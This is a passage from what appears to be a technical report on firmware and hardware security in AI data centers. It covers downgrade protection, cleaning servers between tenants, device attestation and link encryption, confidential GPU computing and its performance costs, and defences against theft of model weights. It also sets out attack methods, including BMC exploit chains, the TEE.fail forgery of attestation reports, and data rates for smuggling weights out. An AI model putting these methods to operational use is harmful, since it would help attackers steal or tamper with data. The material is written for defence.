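Fuses work well for this because they are permanent, although a voltage glitch like Kate's might still make a chip misread them. As with signatures, the device should check the security version at every start and during updates.

Without rollback protection, an attacker can reinstall old firmware and exploit a bug the provider has already patched. For example, a customer who rents a whole server could use the official tools to install ConnectX firmware from before the fix for CVE-2025-23299, then exploit that flaw to run code on the card.

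### What NVIDIA documents

NVIDIA publishes the most detail about its network cards. During an update, a card with secure firmware checks the new version against a list of forbidden versions, and NVIDIA's documentation shows a separate field for a minimum version. On cards that support secure boot, NVIDIA says an administrator can also query the security version in the eFuses, the security version of the installed image, and the setting that determines when the card raises the eFuse version to match the image's.

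These mechanisms may not block every vulnerable release. NVIDIA's January 2026 release notes for ConnectX-7 firmware 28.43.4100 list 28.43.2566, which predates the fix for CVE-2025-23299, among the versions NVIDIA tested for upgrades or downgrades. NVIDIA apparently hadn't blocked that older version three months after disclosing the flaw, so an operator has to check the security versions on its own cards.

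Large customers can also sign ConnectX firmware with their own keys and add their own list of forbidden versions. A card set up to trust only those keys should reject an old image that has only NVIDIA's signature. The customer would then have to sign every update and protect the keys.

BlueField DPUs also have a protection for the operating system on their Arm cores. NVIDIA's *Release Notes Change Log History* describes an upgrade that installs a new boot loader and revokes an old Secure Boot certificate. Software that depends on that certificate should no longer start, whatever its version number.

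NVIDIA explains less about how its data-center GPUs block downgrades. On Ampere, the chip's fuses hold a version number for Booter, but NVIDIA doesn't say when it raises that number. For Hopper, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrades from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as unsupported for customers who use its confidential computing features. That could mean that the hardware blocks the downgrade or only that NVIDIA won't help with it.

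The fullest explanation of downgrade blocking, NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, covers its automotive chips. At start-up, those chips compare each program's version with a minimum stored in their fuses. NVIDIA sets the fuses for its own firmware on the production line, and software can't change them later. If data-center GPUs worked the same way, raising the minimum would protect new GPUs but not the ones customers already had.

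NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* describes a setting on the DGX H100's BMC that permits downgrades. Anyone with the BMC's address and an administrator password can turn it on. The setting removes downgrade protection from devices that rely on the BMC to compare versions, though a device with a minimum version in its own fuses should still refuse firmware below that minimum.

### What an operator gives up

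Once a device has raised its minimum firmware version, the operator can't return to an earlier version if the new one proves unreliable. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* describes a case where a downgrade was necessary. An updater for DGX servers installed a newer ConnectX-4 firmware version than NVIDIA recommended. NVIDIA corrected the updater, but customers who already had the newer version had to force a downgrade.

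Intel lets customers decide whether to block downgrades. Its E810 network card, also an option in the DGX H100, accepts only firmware that Intel has signed, but doesn't raise the minimum allowed version automatically. Kitszel (2024), in *Proposal for new devlink command to enforce firmware security*, argues that the protection should stay optional because some Intel customers won't accept it otherwise. The proposal would let an administrator raise the minimum through Linux during an update. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains Linux's networking code, objected that the Linux interface has no authentication, so the card can't verify that the request is trustworthy.

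Meta, one of the few large operators to describe its practice publicly, made the opposite choice for its own network card. Trager (2025), in *eth*, explains that the card rejects any update below its minimum version and raises that minimum only after the new firmware has started successfully. The host's driver can report the minimum but doesn't control it. This design is better for security because nobody can forget to raise the minimum and a compromised host can't skip that step. It is also easier for Meta, which controls both the firmware and the servers, than for Intel, which has to satisfy many customers.

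Using a security version number separate from the firmware version makes the trade-off less severe. If the manufacturer raises it only for releases that fix serious flaws, operators can still roll back ordinary releases. OCP's specification for data-center NVMe drives requires this arrangement.

### Cleaning servers between tenants

When a customer returns a bare-metal server (one rented whole, without a hypervisor), the provider has to clean its devices as well as its disks before the next customer uses it.

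In February 2019, the firmware security company Eclypsium showed what happens when a provider misses this step, a problem it called Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, changed one bit in the BMC's firmware and created an extra BMC account. They returned the server and later rented the same one again. IBM had removed the extra account but not the altered firmware. The change was harmless, but a malicious customer could have used the same method to leave a backdoor in a server that the next customer would use.

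IBM responded by rewriting the BMC firmware on every returned server, even if it already reported the current version. Altered firmware can also report the current version. IBM also began erasing the BMC's logs and replacing its passwords.

The same job is much larger on a GPU server. An ordinary update can skip a component that seems current. For example, NVIDIA's one-step update of the DGX H100 motherboard includes the BMC only if the operator turns on the force option. That option also permits downgrades, so the provider has to turn it off before handing over the server.

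Installing new firmware doesn't necessarily clear a device's settings either. In NVIDIA's B200 example, the package for the GPU board contained nothing for the InfoROM, so the provider has to check the settings stored there separately. The provider should also cut the power completely, since the altered values that Pry's team left in the GA100 survived an ordinary reset.

If a full firmware rewrite takes two hours, as NVIDIA's update does, it would use about 8 percent of the time on a server rented out one day at a time. Providers can reduce the risk between rewrites by blocking firmware updates from the host, as AWS does with its Nitro Security Chip. A tenant would then need to exploit a bug in a device's running firmware to alter the server that the next customer receives.

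## Device authentication and link encryption with SPDM, IDE and TDISP

After an operator updates a device, someone still has to confirm which firmware it is running, and a customer who rents the server may want to do this without trusting the operator. Three protocols together make this possible. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) lets a device prove its identity and sign a report of its firmware. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the device's PCIe traffic. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts to keep the host from reading it, accept the device and share that memory with it. In *PCI/TSM*, a change to the Linux kernel, Williams describes TDISP as building on device authentication and IDE.

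### How a device proves which firmware it runs

An SPDM exchange has four parts:

1. The device sends a chain of certificates. The chain runs from the manufacturer's root key to a key inside the device, and each key signs the certificate for the next.
2. The verifier sends a random number as a challenge, and the device signs it. An attacker can't replay an old answer because the number changes each time.
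3. The device sends signed measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings.
4. The two sides agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it.

The order can vary. On an H100, the driver and the GPU set up their session before the main GSP firmware starts, and the verifier requests the signed report afterward.

Gu and colleagues traced the process on that GPU. The GPU supplies two of the five certificates in its chain, and the driver supplies the other three. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.

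NVIDIA burns a secret into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its reports. Altered firmware would produce a different key, which wouldn't match the GPU's certificate. A report contains 64 measurements and the driver and VBIOS versions.

The driver and GPU derive 44 keys from their shared secret. Of these, 32 protect the GPU's eight copy engines, which move data between host and GPU memory. Each engine has separate keys for each direction, and for ordinary programs and the kernel.

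### Who supplies the reference values

A hash is useful only if the verifier has a correct value to compare it with. For an NVIDIA GPU, the verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct hashes for those versions, and compares the report's measurements with them. The GPU fails the check if any measurement doesn't match.

NVIDIA runs the services that supply these lists of reference values and check certificates, as well as a remote service that does the whole verification. Customers can run the verifier themselves, but they still need NVIDIA's reference values. Intel's service for checking a CPU and GPU together forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA.

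It makes sense for NVIDIA to supply the values, since nobody else has the firmware's source code. But a match, like a valid signature, proves only that NVIDIA approved the firmware, which may still have bugs. A GPU also passes if an attacker took over its firmware after start-up, because the hashes describe the code as the GPU loaded it. Such a check would therefore not have detected Pry's attack on the GA100.

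A customer normally waits for a successful check before sending the virtual machine any secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says the check typically happens once, at start-up. Customers also have to make sure it happens. In normal confidential mode, the driver refuses work until the verifier or the user marks the GPU as ready. In developer mode, the GPU is ready immediately, even though it would fail attestation, according to NVIDIA (2025).

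### Encrypting the PCIe link

IDE encrypts PCIe packets with AES-GCM, which also adds a tag to detect tampering. Someone who taps the connection cannot read the data, and the receiver should reject altered or repeated packets. IDE can also protect the whole path between the CPU and a device, so that a PCIe switch cannot decrypt the data it forwards.

Both ends of the encrypted link need the same keys. The virtual machine doesn't trust the host to choose them, so a trusted component of the CPU platform, the TEE Security Manager, installs them. According to *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, this manager is firmware on a separate processor in AMD's design and software in a protected CPU mode in Intel's and Arm's. Because it has communicated directly with the device, it can later certify the device at the virtual machine's request.

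IDE protects data only between the two ends of the connection. The device has to decrypt the data to use it, so compromised firmware on the device can still copy or change it.

### Admitting a device to private memory

TDISP controls when a device may use a virtual machine's private memory. It applies to a device interface, which can be a whole device or one virtual function, and moves it through these states:

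1. *Unlocked:* the host configures the interface and assigns it to the virtual machine.
2. *Locked:* the device freezes the settings that affect security, such as its address ranges, and reports them. The virtual machine checks this report and the firmware measurements.
3. *Running:* the virtual machine has accepted the interface, which can now read and write private memory. A marker bit in each encrypted packet identifies this trusted traffic, and the IOMMU still limits which memory the interface can reach.
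4. *Error:* somebody has changed a locked setting or broken the secure connection. The interface stops handling the virtual machine's confidential data and has to go through the sequence again.

Locking the settings before the check prevents the host from presenting a safe configuration and then changing it after the virtual machine has accepted the device.

TDISP also makes a device's firmware more important to security. Without it, devices can't access a confidential virtual machine's private memory. The virtual machine encrypts data before copying it to a shared buffer, so a malicious network card or drive receives only encrypted data. With TDISP, a device that the virtual machine accepts can read private memory directly, and a bug in the device's firmware could expose that memory. A GPU needs the unencrypted data anyway, but a network card often doesn't, so a cautious customer might accept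 the GPU but not the network card.

### What Hopper and Blackwell support

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs need a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, which create confidential virtual machines. The CPU encrypts data for a Hopper GPU in software and passes it through a shared buffer. The GPU then decrypts the data in a protected part of its own memory.

NVIDIA designed Blackwell to avoid the shared buffer by using TDISP and IDE to access private memory directly. But according to Gu and colleagues, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver supports only shared buffers on both generations. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found the same with version 595 in June 2026.

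| GPUs and mode | GPUs in one virtual machine | PCIe transfers | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through shared buffers | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted, through shared buffers | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted, through shared buffers with driver 595 | Encrypted |

Direct access also requires operating system support and newer CPU features, either AMD's SEV-TIO or Intel's TDX Connect. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, was the first version with PCIe link encryption and device authentication. That month, *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) proposed code for AMD's implementation of TDISP's lock and accept steps. This was the second of four planned phases, and the third adds access to private memory. Intel's support was also at an early stage. In May, Linux developers merged a basic component for managing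 TDX into a development branch (Gao, 2026, *coco/tdx-host*).

Protected PCIe is for AI models that need more than one Hopper GPU. One virtual machine gets all eight GPUs and the four NVSwitches. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. According to a reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, an attacker with physical access could compromise data on NVLink, but would need a rare protocol analyzer and would probably have to modify the circuit board. The switches also handle the data unencrypted, so it is important that attestation in this mode covers them as well as the GPUs.

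Protected PCIe also can't replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. Each transfer advances a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key. If the counter runs out, transfers fail and the application crashes. NVIDIA tells customers to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink. NVIDIA's August 2025 software allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, but a user in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver 590. NVLink encryption should protect against somebody tapping the connections. It protects against a compromised NVSwitch only if the switch doesn't have the keys, and NVIDIA did not address this in its announcement.

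Data in an H100's own memory is unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory, but this is doubtful. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips are outside the GPU's package.

The same release covers GPUs and NVSwitches but includes no confidential mode for ConnectX or BlueField cards. A ConnectX card can sign a report of its firmware, but that alone doesn't give it access to a virtual machine's private memory. NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing. A malicious network card therefore can't use it to read GPU memory, but data sent between servers has to take a slower path through host memory.

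### How much performance the encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on B200 GPUs with confidential computing on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low overhead figures, but they published the unfavorable results too.

| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| One GPU, patched serving software | About 1% or less in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
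| Four GPUs, large model with long replies | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, the same model | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |

Sending commands to the GPU causes much of the slowdown. The CPU must submit each piece of work through an encrypted channel to the GSP, which raised the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. A language model can need almost 200 submissions per output step. In a simplified test, submitting them separately made a step take 2.41 times as long with encryption as without it. Recording the whole step and submitting it once reduced this to 1.04 times.

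Encryption also slows standard serving software, which normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU continues working. With encryption on, the GPU has to wait for the copy. The first two rows of the table cover different models, but Asad and Grunseid report that patching this problem reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without encryption.

With several GPUs, NVLink encryption causes a slowdown that patches can't remove. It reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18 percent and made small writes take about four times as long. For all-reduce, an operation that combines results from every GPU, the study reports a 10 percent loss, but its measurements of 185 GB/s without encryption and 156 GB/s with it imply about 16 percent. The effect on a service depends on how much the GPUs communicate. On eight GPUs, the performance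 loss rose to about 14 percent when replies were only 256 tokens long.

NVIDIA's tests on a B300 gave broadly similar results. The company advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, and its table shows throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent. Protection therefore slows well-configured inference fairly little, but it slows training noticeably more.

### What the H100 leaves exposed

Gu and colleagues identified six paths that data can take between a confidential virtual machine and an H100. NVIDIA had added encryption to existing software, and the protection differs from path to path.

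The driver encrypts the contents of each command it sends to the GSP but leaves the queue's metadata in plain text in shared memory. An attacker on the host can track which commands are active and may be able to make the GSP repeat, skip or reorder them. The duration of a transfer can also reveal its size.

Another weakness affects how the GPU clears memory for reuse. The driver signs the clearing commands, so an attacker can't change them, but nothing protects the signal that clearing is finished. An attacker might forge that signal to make the driver reuse memory before it has been cleared. Newer drivers have an encryption key for this path but don't use it yet. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue records as well as the commands.

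None of these weaknesses directly exposes model weights. The weights travel through CUDA, which is closed source, so Gu and colleagues could only infer how that path works. When Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the host, they recorded calls to the decryption software for 8.44 GiB, so practically all of the data must have crossed PCIe encrypted. But they were measuring performance and did not audit the system's security.

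### The December 2025 flaws in IDE

On December 9, 2025, the industry disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification itself. Four Intel employees had found them, and The Hacker News (2025) gives their names:

- CVE-2025-9612, Forbidden IDE Reordering, lets an attacker change the order of some packets without detection, so the receiver may use old data.
- CVE-2025-9613, Completion Timeout Redirection, concerns read requests that time out. Each request has a number that matches it to its reply. If a device reuses the number too soon, it may accept the wrong reply.
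- CVE-2025-9614, Delayed Posted Redirection, can occur when a device moves from one virtual machine to another. If the device doesn't clear the connection and change the keys properly, a delayed write from the old session may take effect in the new one.

An attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe connection to exploit the flaws described in CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025). The note lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as not affected, without giving NVIDIA's reasons. One possible reason is that NVIDIA's GPUs were still using shared buffers instead of IDE.

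AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) rates each flaw 1.8 out of 10 and names the EPYC 9005 processors as possibly affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9614* (2025) gives that flaw 6.5 under an older version of the scoring system. AMD's low score seems reasonable for a data center with good physical security. But customers use IDE partly to protect against attackers on the PCIe connection, so the flaws matter more to them than the score suggests.

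PCI-SIG, which maintains the PCIe standard, has drafted a correction for future versions, and manufacturers can also apply it to current PCIe 5 systems. Customers have to wait for firmware updates from their suppliers, and their operating systems may not detect an attack in the meantime.

### How TEE.fail forged attestation reports

Attestation depends on the signing key staying secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such a key from a server with an Intel CPU that had passed all of Intel's checks. They spent under $1,000 to build a probe that fits between the CPU and its DDR5 memory. Earlier researchers had estimated the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

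Intel's memory encryption always produces the same ciphertext when the same data is written to the same address. Chuang and colleagues controlled the host's operating system, so they could put the data they wanted on the memory module they were probing. They then watched the module while Intel's attestation software signed a report. The software read entries from a table of values to compute the signature. The team recognized these entries in encrypted form and used them to work out the secret key from a single signature.

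Anyone with that key could sign a report for a virtual machine that had no protection. A customer who accepts reports from any genuine Intel CPU could no longer trust them, because the forgery would look the same as a real report. Intel can revoke a key it knows was stolen, but an attacker who owns a server can extract its key in secret.

The team passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads with no protection. They did this without stealing a key from an NVIDIA GPU, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own. The CPU and GPU sign separate reports, and a customer relies on the software in the virtual machine to connect them. Once the team could forge the CPU's report, that software could misreport which GPU it was using.

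The attack also works on AMD's Zen 5 processors, where the researchers extracted a signing key from a program in a confidential virtual machine. They reported the attack to Intel in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, and all three acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it won't release a fix because it doesn't promise protection against physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption in existing CPUs with an update.

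AMD does sometimes fix physical attacks that it doesn't promise to prevent. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for one such attack, on its security processor. AMD probably fixed this one because a firmware update could stop it.

An attacker may not need a probe if the CPU's security firmware has a bug. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a missing check that lets a host administrator change where some Zen 5 processors send requests meant for devices. This could let the administrator interfere with a confidential virtual machine. AMD rates the flaw 5.9 and has released or scheduled fixes.

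In their 2026 summary, Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun checking whether a server is in a secure data center. Some are also introducing lists of individual CPUs they trust, so a key from a server in someone's home would no longer be enough. Both measures make a forged report harder to use, but customers again have to trust the data center's operators.

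## How much device firmware matters for protecting model weights

Someone who wants to steal a model can bribe an employee, trick someone into revealing a password or exploit a bug in the software that serves the model. Attacking device firmware is usually harder than any of these, and is worth the effort only if it gives the attacker access to weights they couldn't otherwise reach or hides the theft. An attacker who wants to alter the weights rather than steal them needs write access, but doesn't have to get a large file out of the data center.

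### The case that firmware matters a lot

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for AI companies that expect attacks from the most capable governments. It calls firmware protection essential because firmware "implements all other security mechanisms". An attacker who can change an accelerator's firmware can turn off the memory isolation, attestation and encryption that depend on it. This argument applies most to companies that use confidential computing, because it leaves firmware as one of the few routes to the weights.

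GPUs hold the weights unencrypted, and network cards use GPUDirect RDMA to carry them between servers. Security software on the host might log every program that opens the weights file and still miss a copy made by a GPU or network card.

In January 2024, NVIDIA patched a flaw in the DGX A100 server's management controller (BMC) that let an attacker on the network run code without logging in or first controlling the host. Eclypsium (2024) argued that an attacker could use the flaw to leave a backdoor in the BMC's firmware and then control all the software on the server, including models and their training data.

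NVIDIA's offensive security team built nine working exploits for the BMC firmware it examined. Its findings show how an attacker could get from the network to the host:

1. The attacker guesses user names and times the BMC's replies. The BMC compares names one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly.
2. With a valid name, the attacker uses a flaw known since 2013 to get a hash of that user's password, then tests likely passwords against the hash offline.
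3. After logging in, the attacker uses the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change how the host starts. This opens a command line on the host without a password.

Secure Boot was off on the test machine, but the team also found a way to turn it off from the BMC. The host's disk was unencrypted, so an attacker could have copied any weights stored there.

Attackers have exploited BMC flaws too. Cyber Security News reports that CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of exploited flaws in June 2025. The flaw lets a remote attacker bypass the login on a common make of BMC firmware, and it was reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list. A BMC doesn't normally hold or carry the weights, so this is good evidence that firmware can let an attacker into a server but weaker evidence that attackers target GPUs or network cards.

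### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (October 29, 2026) presents an attack demonstration that Eclypsium developed with NVIDIA. It showed how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. Eclypsium's summary refers to infrastructure in general, so the result isn't specific evidence about GPU or network card firmware.

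The demonstration is more about changing a model's behavior than stealing its weights. An attacker who changes how a model reasons doesn't need to send anything out of the data center, so a company that only watches for large outgoing transfers would miss the attack.

Attackers can also alter a model without compromising any firmware. Eclypsium describes how the GPUHammer attack flipped bits in an A6000 GPU's memory, cutting a model's accuracy from 80 percent to under 1 percent. Users would soon notice damage that severe. An attack that changed only certain answers would require more knowledge of the model but could go unnoticed for much longer.

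NVIDIA's involvement makes the demonstration more credible because the company has little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in systems built around its products. Eclypsium has a clearer interest in the result because it sells firmware monitoring, including for NVIDIA's H100. It had also joined NVIDIA's startup program less than a year before the demonstration (Eclypsium, 2025).

Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a database of 15 million known-good firmware images, which the company uses to look for tampering before attackers can steal a model. A compromised device might defeat the comparison by returning a clean copy of its firmware.

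### The case that firmware matters less

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to attack a company's weights, including compromised hardware and much simpler methods. The experts estimated each method's chance of success against an average technology company with basic security.

An amateur has an estimated 40 to 60 percent chance of succeeding at social engineering, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, and a crime syndicate has more than an 80 percent chance. For bribery, the estimate for a crime syndicate is 60 to 80 percent. Success here means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them, and a leading AI company should be harder to attack than an average one. Still, far more people can send a convincing email than can find a usable bug in GPU firmware.

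RAND's experts also generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An employee with permission to copy the weights doesn't need an exploit.

Data on ordinary break-ins also supports this view. In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, cited by Eclypsium, stolen credentials had long been the most common way in, and software vulnerabilities had nearly caught up. Attacks on VPNs and other network edge devices had risen almost eightfold. Those devices run firmware too, but a company can secure them without examining its GPUs.

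Some copies of the weights may be much easier to steal than the one in a GPU. According to the talk *Security*, AI labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND also warns about forgotten backups and files left over from training.

Even an attacker who targets GPU memory may not need to alter firmware. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including weights.

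Many firmware attacks require control of the host, which without confidential computing is already enough to copy the weights. Compromising the firmware then mainly gives the attacker persistence, which is less useful for stealing weights than for spying, because a model has to be copied only once. Persistence would still help an attacker who wanted every later version.

This objection doesn't apply to every attacker. A tenant who exploits a network card through its virtual function doesn't control the host, and neither does someone who breaks into a BMC from the network. Governments may also attack firmware when easier routes are closed, as the state-made drive implants suggest. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so the lack of a known theft of weights through GPU firmware is weak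 evidence that governments couldn't carry one out.

### Where RAND's security levels place firmware

RAND's report introduced the five security levels that AI companies and policymakers now often refer to. Each level describes the attacks a system should be able to stop and includes the protections from the levels below it. The budgets in the table are RAND's upper estimates for a single operation.

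| Level | Attacker | Budget | Main firmware and hardware measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Modern devices with a hardware root of trust |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | $10,000 | Firmware security updates on production systems within 21 days |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Critical firmware updates within 7 days, and hardware from reviewed suppliers |
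| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | $10 million | Source-code audits of hardware, confidential computing and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | $1 billion | Formal verification of key hardware, and very few permitted suppliers |

At SL2 and SL3, firmware mostly needs to be kept up to date. This can be difficult when a server maker is slow. Customers who had seven days from NVIDIA's bulletin to patch CVE-2025-23299 would have missed the deadline by about four months if they had waited for Dell's advisory.

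At SL4, RAND no longer trusts general-purpose hardware at the points that matter most for security. It wants every connection out of the protected area to go through simple, specialized hardware that can't run arbitrary code. It also wants companies to audit the source code of all their hardware, and calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap". Customers can't close this gap alone because they don't have the source code.

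In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. One of its proposals was a sealed device that could run a model and adjust it in limited ways but had no function for exporting the weights. The hardware would enforce these limits, so a faulty program couldn't get around them just because it had a valid signature.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels show that firmware matters much more when the attacker is a government, but the disagreement makes it unclear how much it matters.

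### What the draft SL5 standard adds

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues drafted detailed requirements based on some of RAND's ideas. They belong to a nonprofit task force that works with security staff from AI companies and aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Their draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and new chip features.

Under the draft, any system with direct access to the weights has to be in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network within a single building. The accelerators there have to meet several requirements:

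- They accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even if an attacker fully controls the host.
- They prove which firmware they are running, and check each other before exchanging data.
- They decide which parts of their memory the host can access, and the host can't override them.
- They encrypt the data they send to each other.
- They run only signed code, including the small GPU programs that make up an AI workload.

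Signing each GPU program separately isn't enough, because a compromised host might run approved programs in a harmful order. For example, it might run one program that moves data to a buffer, then another that sends the buffer's contents elsewhere. The draft suggests having firmware check the order, or combining the steps into larger programs that the company has verified. If firmware checks the order, security depends on it even more, because a firmware bug could undo the protection.

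Buyers also have to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. They check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the device rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would catch a missing signature check, but they could easily miss a bug in signed code like the one Pry's team exploited.

Current products don't meet all these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's protected environment to isolate memory and verify code. The usual threat models for commercial accelerators also exclude physical attacks, although TEE.fail showed that these can be cheap.

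The draft has fewer specific requirements for firmware in network cards, DPUs and drives. For devices other than accelerators, it leaves start-up checks to existing rules such as CNSSI 1253, which covers US national security systems. This gap is less serious because data has to leave the accelerator encrypted, so a compromised network card couldn't read the weights it carried.

Other recent work also gives hardware more attention. IFP's proposal for a national program to reach SL5 lists hardware security first among the main needs. Cyber Security News reports that NIST, the US standards agency, published guidance in May 2026 that adapts 60 security controls to high-performance computers used for AI.

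### Limiting how fast weights can leave

A company can also make weights harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the data center. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the time needed to copy it.

| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s, a fast network card | 20 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours |
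| 1 Mb/s | 93 days |
| 12.7 kb/s, or 5 percent of the model per year | 20 years |

A useful limit may have to be well below 1 Mb/s. RAND points out that a thief might copy only 4 bits of each weight and still have a good model. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, that copy would take about 23 days at 1 Mb/s. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the whole, which would cut the time to about nine days.

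The limit also has to be enforced by a device the attacker doesn't control. If a company sets it on the server's network card, the card's own firmware slows the traffic, so an attacker who controls that firmware can ignore the limit and send at full speed. A limit on a BlueField DPU can still work if the host is compromised, but not if the BlueField itself is, and because of the card's known flaws, an attacker on the host may be able to compromise it too.

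Suppose all traffic leaving the cluster has to pass through a separate device that forwards only 1 Mb/s. A compromised network card can still send at 400 Gb/s, but the device delays or discards the excess. The attacker would have to break into that device as well or find another way out, such as a management port with its own connection. RAND suggests enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more data and have no settings for an attacker to change.

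The limit on outbound transfer speed belongs at the edge of the cluster because GPUs in different servers need fast connections to each other. A compromised card could still copy weights to another server inside the cluster, but the limit would also slow any transfer out from that server.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously interfere with legitimate work. Whether they are practical depends on how much data a model has to send out. RAND's example for SL4 allows 5 percent of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, this is about 400 tokens (word fragments) per second at four bytes each. That may be enough for a research team but is far too little for a popular public service.

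Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies make better use of a limit on outgoing data by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by combining results before they leave the enclave. They acknowledge that their limit might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centers, because larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives.

A company that keeps copies of a model at several sites also has to add up the outgoing data from all of them. If each of 20 sites could send out 5 percent of the model a year, an attacker who controlled them all could take a different 5 percent from each and have the whole model within a year.

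Limits on outgoing data don't protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send at 1 Mb/s, and an attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights may need nothing else. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can pass on some valuable research ideas in a brief conversation. Limits on outgoing data also don't stop an attacker from altering the weights.

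### Which defenses to choose first

The table ranks defenses for a company that runs its own servers and mainly wants to prevent theft of model weights, starting with cheap measures against common attacks.

| Rank | Defense | Attacker it mainly stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, and hardware security keys | Insiders and people with stolen passwords | Low, with some inconvenience for researchers |
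| 2 | A separate management network and prompt firmware updates | Attackers on the network | Low to moderate, including downtime |
| 3 | A limit on outgoing data, enforced outside the servers | Anyone who has to send the weights over the network | Moderate for internal use, very high for a public service |
| 4 | Strict IOMMU and ACS settings, and no firmware updates from the tenant's host | Tenants, and attackers who control one device | Slower transfers |
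| 5 | Confidential computing with attestation | Host administrators and malware with their privileges | Usually small for inference, 10–13 percent for training in one test |
| 6 | Hardware audits and tamper protection | Supply-chain attackers and people with physical access | High, with years of work by manufacturers |

The limit on outgoing data ranks above confidential computing because it works however the attacker got in and doesn't depend on the GPU's firmware being free of bugs. A company that serves a model to the public may have to rank confidential computing first, since it can't set a low enough limit. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next major step, though they considered it immature in 2024.

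A cloud provider should rank the fourth measure near the top because its tenants are potential attackers from the start. A company that uses its servers only for its own work can reasonably accept faster, less strict settings if it has a strong limit at the edge of the cluster.

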